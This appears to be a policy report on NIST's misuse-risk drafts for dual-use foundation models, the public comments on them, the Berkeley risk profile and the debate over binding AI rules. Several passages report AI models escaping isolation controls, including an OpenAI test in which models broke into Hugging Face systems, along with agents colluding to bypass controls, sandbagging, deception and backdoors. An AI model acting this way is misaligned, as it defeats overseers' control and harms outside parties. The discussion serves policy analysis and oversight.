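Both drafts let companies set their own limits, so Alder could have released its model under either. Under the first draft, it would have written down a threshold for each threat during planning. That makes the limit harder to move after a bad result, although AISI let companies refine their thresholds as the expected benefits grew. Under the second draft, the developer still documents that a release is within its risk tolerance, but AISI no longer recommends a threshold for each threat.

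The change to the margin of safety matters for the same reason. In the first draft, a larger margin meant that developers had to stay further below their limit. In the second, the margin corrects the estimate for error, which restrains developers only if they have a limit to compare the corrected estimate with.

AISI also weakened the role of outsiders. The first draft recommended red teams of external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the developer, but in the second draft, independence is one factor to consider. Practice 7.2 of the first draft recommended that developers share information with independent recipients who had the power to disclose failings publicly. The second draft drops that recommendation and changes the stated purpose of sharing from promoting accountability to advancing the science of AI safety.

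Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder to score. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are public and can do little to monitor how people use them. AISI kept the warning about recall but moved the discussion out of the main practices. It added that a developer could offer the model through an online service before releasing the weights, and could work with hosting platforms against versions that people have altered for misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* says the aim is to make the guidance proportionate and useful for open developers.

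AISI's second draft gives developers more help in estimating risk. It adds appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, and it extends transparency reports to cover tests done after release. But it weakens the advice on when a risk estimate should lead developers to stop.

### The final version that never came

AISI released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked one of the orders it was based on. Comments closed on 15 March. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page last updated that January, lists the document only as a "Second Public Draft". The centre's list of updates on the NIST website, which runs to October 2026, includes the second draft but no final version, so the draft appears not to have been finalised.

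CAISI, AISI's successor, has continued the numbered series with documents about measurement. It released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated tests, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST AI 800-3 covers the statistics of evaluation. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift, the extra help a model gives its user, for comment until 22 February. Uplift is close to what AISI called marginal risk, so this work could make Practice 1.3 easier to carry out, but it would not settle what a developer should do when the uplift is large.

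### Government testing of the same models

The government has also been testing models itself. AISI and its British counterpart were running joint tests of unreleased models before CAISI replaced AISI. By October 2026, after the president's order on terminology, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST page describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are much the same risks that the misuse-risk draft covers.

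In May 2026 the Department of Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit models for testing. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that the press release then disappeared from the department's website, and cites a Washington Post report that attributed the removal to sensitivities within the White House. The removal left the public with less official information about the agreements, but it does not show that they ended.

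CAISI has also assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2. These tests can inform buyers and other agencies, but they cannot stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

A 2026 executive order asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before releasing them to the public. By 3 August the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House official who confirmed this gave no details. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Anyone can read the misuse-risk draft and compare a company's conduct with it, but outsiders could not tell whether the unpublished framework contained the thresholds that AISI had dropped,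 or what would happen if a model did badly.

In October 2026 the government addressed part of what AISI had left out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from CAISSI and two security agencies, lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and shutting it down, strengthening containment before work resumes, and notifying the government. They apply during training and evaluation, when a model may be able to do damage before any customer has used it.

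## How did commenters judge the documents, and how did NIST respond?

NIST put both of its 2024 texts out for public comment. It lists about 80 submissions on the April 2024 draft of the Generative AI Profile alone, including ones from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, universities, advocacy groups and a few private individuals. NIST could respond to those comments, and to the ones on the first misuse-risk draft, by revising the next version. It never published a version after the second misuse-risk draft, so comments on that draft have received no such response.

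Nearly all commenters were polite. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called itself a "staunch advocate" of NIST's work on AI governance, and groups that wanted much stricter guidance also praised the agency. Organisations that hope to influence an agency are usually polite to it, so their specific requests are more informative than their praise.

### Asking for more than the science can support

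Companies were asking NIST for flexibility before there was a draft of the Profile. In February 2024, Axios (2024) reported that companies commonly said in their comments that rules should not be too strict or prescriptive. OpenAI cited its own internal testing and risk audits, and urged the government to work with outside experts.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members, including AI developers, objected that NIST's draft marked more than 315 actions as "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat them as a minimum (SIIA, 2024). Some companies could not take some of these actions. A firm that only buys access to a model cannot document where the training data came from, and the model's designer may be unable to monitor what customers do with it. SIIA also thought it was too early to expect outside audits, because auditors had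 no standard methods and might expose trade secrets or sensitive data.

NIST conceded a lot on this. The final Profile has just over 200 actions, fewer than the draft had marked as foundational, and organisations decide which of them apply. NIST conceded less on structure. SIIA argued that 11 of the 12 risks already fitted under the trustworthiness qualities in the AI RMF, such as safety and privacy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) also wanted NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the framework's general ones. NIST kept its separate list of 12 risks but named the relevant qualities under each.

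SIIA had a similar complaint about the first misuse-risk draft. AISI began that document by admitting that little was known about measuring misuse, then recommended practices that seemed to depend on such measurements. SIIA (2024) wanted AISI to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it. Its best reason was that a practice nobody could yet carry out might become a legal duty, because lawmakers had begun to write NIST's guidance into statutes. Colorado did this in the act it has since repealed. SIIA still called the draft "a productive first step".

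The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, agreed about the science. It noted that AISI wanted developers to measure threat profiles but did not explain how to develop or prioritise them. The Alliance thought NIST should call for research into safety methods instead of assuming that developers could already apply them.

AISI partly addressed these comments. In the second draft, it acknowledged the limits of current science in a footnote and added appendices on testing, but it did not separate feasible practices from aspirational ones. Leaving them unsorted was probably wise, since a company could treat the "aspirational" label as permission to skip a practice, and some methods will only improve if companies try them.

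### Open models and everyone after the first developer

The AI Alliance also complained that AISI's advice suited closed models much better than open ones. Under Objectives 5 and 6 of the first draft, developers should be able to withdraw access to a model, monitor its use and moderate its behaviour after release, which nobody can do reliably once the weights are public. Objective 3, on theft, makes little sense for weights the developer intends to give away.

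The Alliance also argued that a model's first developer often knows too little to judge the risk, because it can't anticipate every use. Summarising a restaurant's lunch options is harmless, for example, but summarising threats from a terrorist group is not. The Alliance wanted AISI either to cover everyone in the supply chain or to limit developers' responsibilities to the risks they are best placed to reduce. SIIA made much the same point and noted that NIST had already taken the broader view in the Generative AI Profile.

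This argument works better for careless customers than for attackers. Someone who downloads a model to remove its safeguards will not follow guidance written for responsible users. The developer's decision to publish the weights is then one of the few points where anyone can intervene.

AISI accepted much of the complaint. The second draft has advice for eight other groups and for developers of open models, and it includes marginal risk in its scope, as the Alliance had asked. The last change brought the guidance closer to a 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body for leading developers, had asked for consistency with that report and with the AI RMF. The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, although the second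 draft still concentrates on initial developers.

### Thresholds, outside checks and biological risk

Other commenters thought the guidance was too loose. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, recommended in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that companies decide which levels of risk are unacceptable before measuring them. AISI's first draft had included similar advice, but the second draft dropped it. Without it, a company can pick a limit that its results already meet. The group also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith, and to report security incidents as well as confirmed misuse.

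The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, told NIST that developers should not decide whether to deploy a model by comparing an estimate of its risk with a risk threshold. It wanted the guidance to allow for capability thresholds, where a developer names an ability and the safeguards that a model with that ability needs. These are easier to apply, because testing whether a model can do a task is simpler than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Practice 2.1 of the second draft, which matches expected abilities to safeguards, is close to this, so NIST's apparent retreat from thresholds may have been partly a move to another kind. This would not satisfy the Center for AI Policy, because a company can plan its safeguards without deciding how much remaining risk is too much.

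Biosecurity researchers also wanted firmer advice. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's submission, *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), welcomes the new appendix on chemical and biological misuse but describes its gaps. AISI had recommended stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities, but developers could not tell which safeguards work. The centre proposed testing them in uplift studies, where some participants would attempt a task with a fully safeguarded model and others with versions with weaker safeguards. Researchers could then measure how much the safeguards reduce the model's help.

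The centre also worried that the guidance could lead to accidents. A developer whose red team obtains what looks like a recipe for a pathogen may feel pressure to check in a laboratory that it works. AISI had written only that organisations typically find safe substitute tasks more valuable, and the centre wanted it to recommend against the real experiments outright. It also asked NIST to extend the guidance to biological AI models, which people use to analyse or design things like proteins and viral genomes. These models could make the worst attacks much worse, but they are hard for non-experts to use, so the centre wanted developers to test whether a general-purpose model could help someone operate one.

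The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, was more concerned with who assesses the risks. A developer's employees have a strong interest in the outcome, so CDT asked AISI to encourage developers to consult independent experts on threat profiles and test design, include them in red teams, and give independent evaluators access before release. AISI had just weakened its advice on independent red teams, so CDT was asking it to reverse that change and go further. CDT also wanted social scientists involved, because they know more than engineers about how criminals behave.

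### Missing harms and users' privacy

CDT called the second misuse-risk draft a "marked improvement." It accepted the draft's narrow scope because one document could not cover every harm, but asked that developers keep working on discrimination and accidents too. Its objection about rights was that developers monitoring chatbots for misuse could end up reading the very private things people type into them. CDT wanted AISI to recommend monitoring techniques that show developers only anonymous, aggregated information.

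Several groups wanted NIST to address more harms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, commended the first draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but saw a need for more guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The Center for AI Policy asked for a companion document on the same subject. The think tank Institute for Security and Technology (2025) suggested treating the model as a possible insider threat, since an AI agent with legitimate access might drift beyond its task or collude with other agents to bypass controls. It also proposed a new practice, 6.6, under which developers would keep checking how much misuse their monitoring misses.

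NIST's October 2026 practices on control incidents deal mostly with detecting and containing an incident, which is only part of what these groups wanted. NIST published them 19 months after comments on the second draft closed.

*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024), submitted by the consumer group of that name, praised NIST's open process and called the draft Generative AI Profile a strong evaluation of existing risks, but argued that copyright could draw companies' attention away from the other risks. Copyright holders can sue, and statutes set damages, so companies can estimate the cost and have to manage it. Biased or false output mostly harms people outside the company, and companies often address that harm only if they choose to. Garcia feared that companies would overdo copyright compliance and narrow their training data, which could make their models more biased. He asked NIST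 to warn them about this.

Garcia's point applies to voluntary guidance generally. A company with a limited budget for managing risk will spend it first on the duties that somebody can enforce.

He also warned that provenance data can expose sensitive information about the people who made the content. SIIA thought the technology was too immature for NIST to endorse any one approach. NIST still kept provenance as one of the Profile's four main considerations.

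### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to the AI RMF by writing their own profile for developers of the largest models. They published a first version in 2023, before NIST's Profile, and a revised one in January 2025 that reuses actions from NIST's Profile. The revised version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds more specific advice under them.

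| AI RMF subcategory | What NIST asks for | What the Berkeley profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | Clear, documented roles | Take on a task if you have the information and ability to do it, or far more than others in the supply chain |
| Map 1.5 | A documented risk tolerance | Thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
| Map 5.1 | Estimates of likely impacts | A check for catastrophic harm, including from deception, loss of control or the same fault appearing in many systems |
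| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the most significant risks | Red-teaming for dangerous abilities, and continued tracking of risks that nobody can measure yet |
| Manage 1.3 | Planned responses to major risks | Controls such as independent audits, gradual scaling and staged release |

Barrett and colleagues call their high-priority steps the minimum expectation for anyone using the profile, whereas NIST does not define a minimum set of steps. Their example under Map 1.5 is the AI RMF's sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present. NIST's document does not place that sentence under any subcategory.

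The 2025 version covers deception, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests) and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognise a test, in more detail. All three could make test results misleading. For example, a developer who follows GV-1.3-003 in NIST's Profile and tests a model for help with biological weapons could wrongly conclude that the model can't help if it hides its ability. None of NIST's 12 risks is of this kind, perhaps because NIST excluded speculative ones. Barrett and colleagues also expanded their treatment of job losses and of backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that may be impossible to remove.

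The Berkeley profile is also voluntary and has less official standing than NIST's. It expresses the hope that if good practices become normal, developers will be able to compete without giving them up. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) says in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that the AI RMF, with supplements by other researchers, offers the approach frontier developers could adopt most readily. IAPS still wanted NIST or the Frontier Model Forum to decide which activities matter most and write a detailed catalogue of controls for them.

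### Binding rules or voluntary standards

By autumn 2026 the debate had moved from what the guidance should contain to whether guidance was the right approach. In a letter on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check compliance. They cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight, and complained that neither the public nor lawmakers could tell whether companies were keeping their safety commitments. Public Knowledge signed the letter, two years after it had praised NIST's process for developing voluntary standards.

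At least one leading developer also wanted legislation. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments "should enact safety and security requirements". It described an internal test in which its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

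The Federation of American Scientists wanted to improve the voluntary approach. The 2026 executive order on testing, EO 14409, set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber abilities. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to their first "trusted partners". In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes should make the government's judgements more reliable, but developers could still choose not to take part.

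An unsigned proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), goes much further. NIST would work with the Energy Department's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. These levels, based on laboratory biosafety levels and the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, much as they do at large banks, and have full access to the companies' models. Defence contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil liability.

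Under this scheme, Alder and Birch, the two invented companies with identical test results and different risk tolerances, should be assigned the same hazard level and need the same safeguards. Finding the right level is difficult because a developer may not know everything its model can do, whereas a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it has. The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the levels. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) was much less optimistic in its review of OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules. It found that the most important requirements relied on tests, metrics and certified assessors that do not yet exist, and that creating them would take years. SIIA raised the same problem about voluntary practices in 2024, and it is more serious when companies face penalties.

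Outright defences of voluntary standards are hard to find in this debate. Even the libertarian Cato Institute has argued about what sort of law to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed six principles for legislation and executive action, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Londono (2026) replied for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The coalition behind the September letter wanted states to stay free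 to go beyond federal law.

The federal government is the most important current defender of the voluntary approach, and it kept participation optional in EO 14409. The best argument for that choice is that tests are still missing. If Congress writes immature methods into law, companies may spend years complying with the wrong ones. Companies also have their own reasons to be careful. In its 2025 comment, the Institute for Security and Technology listed fewer lawsuits, better chances of winning government contracts, and an advantage in attracting staff, customers and investors. It also expected regulators to scrutinise companies more closely, so part of the business case for voluntary adoption depends on the prospect of regulation.

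RAND reviewed other dangerous industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found that oversight bodies had enforced common security standards because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

Voluntary guidance is also quicker to change than legislation. AISI rewrote the misuse-risk draft in under six months, and Congress would struggle to revise a law that quickly. But NIST was also free to leave the second draft unfinished.
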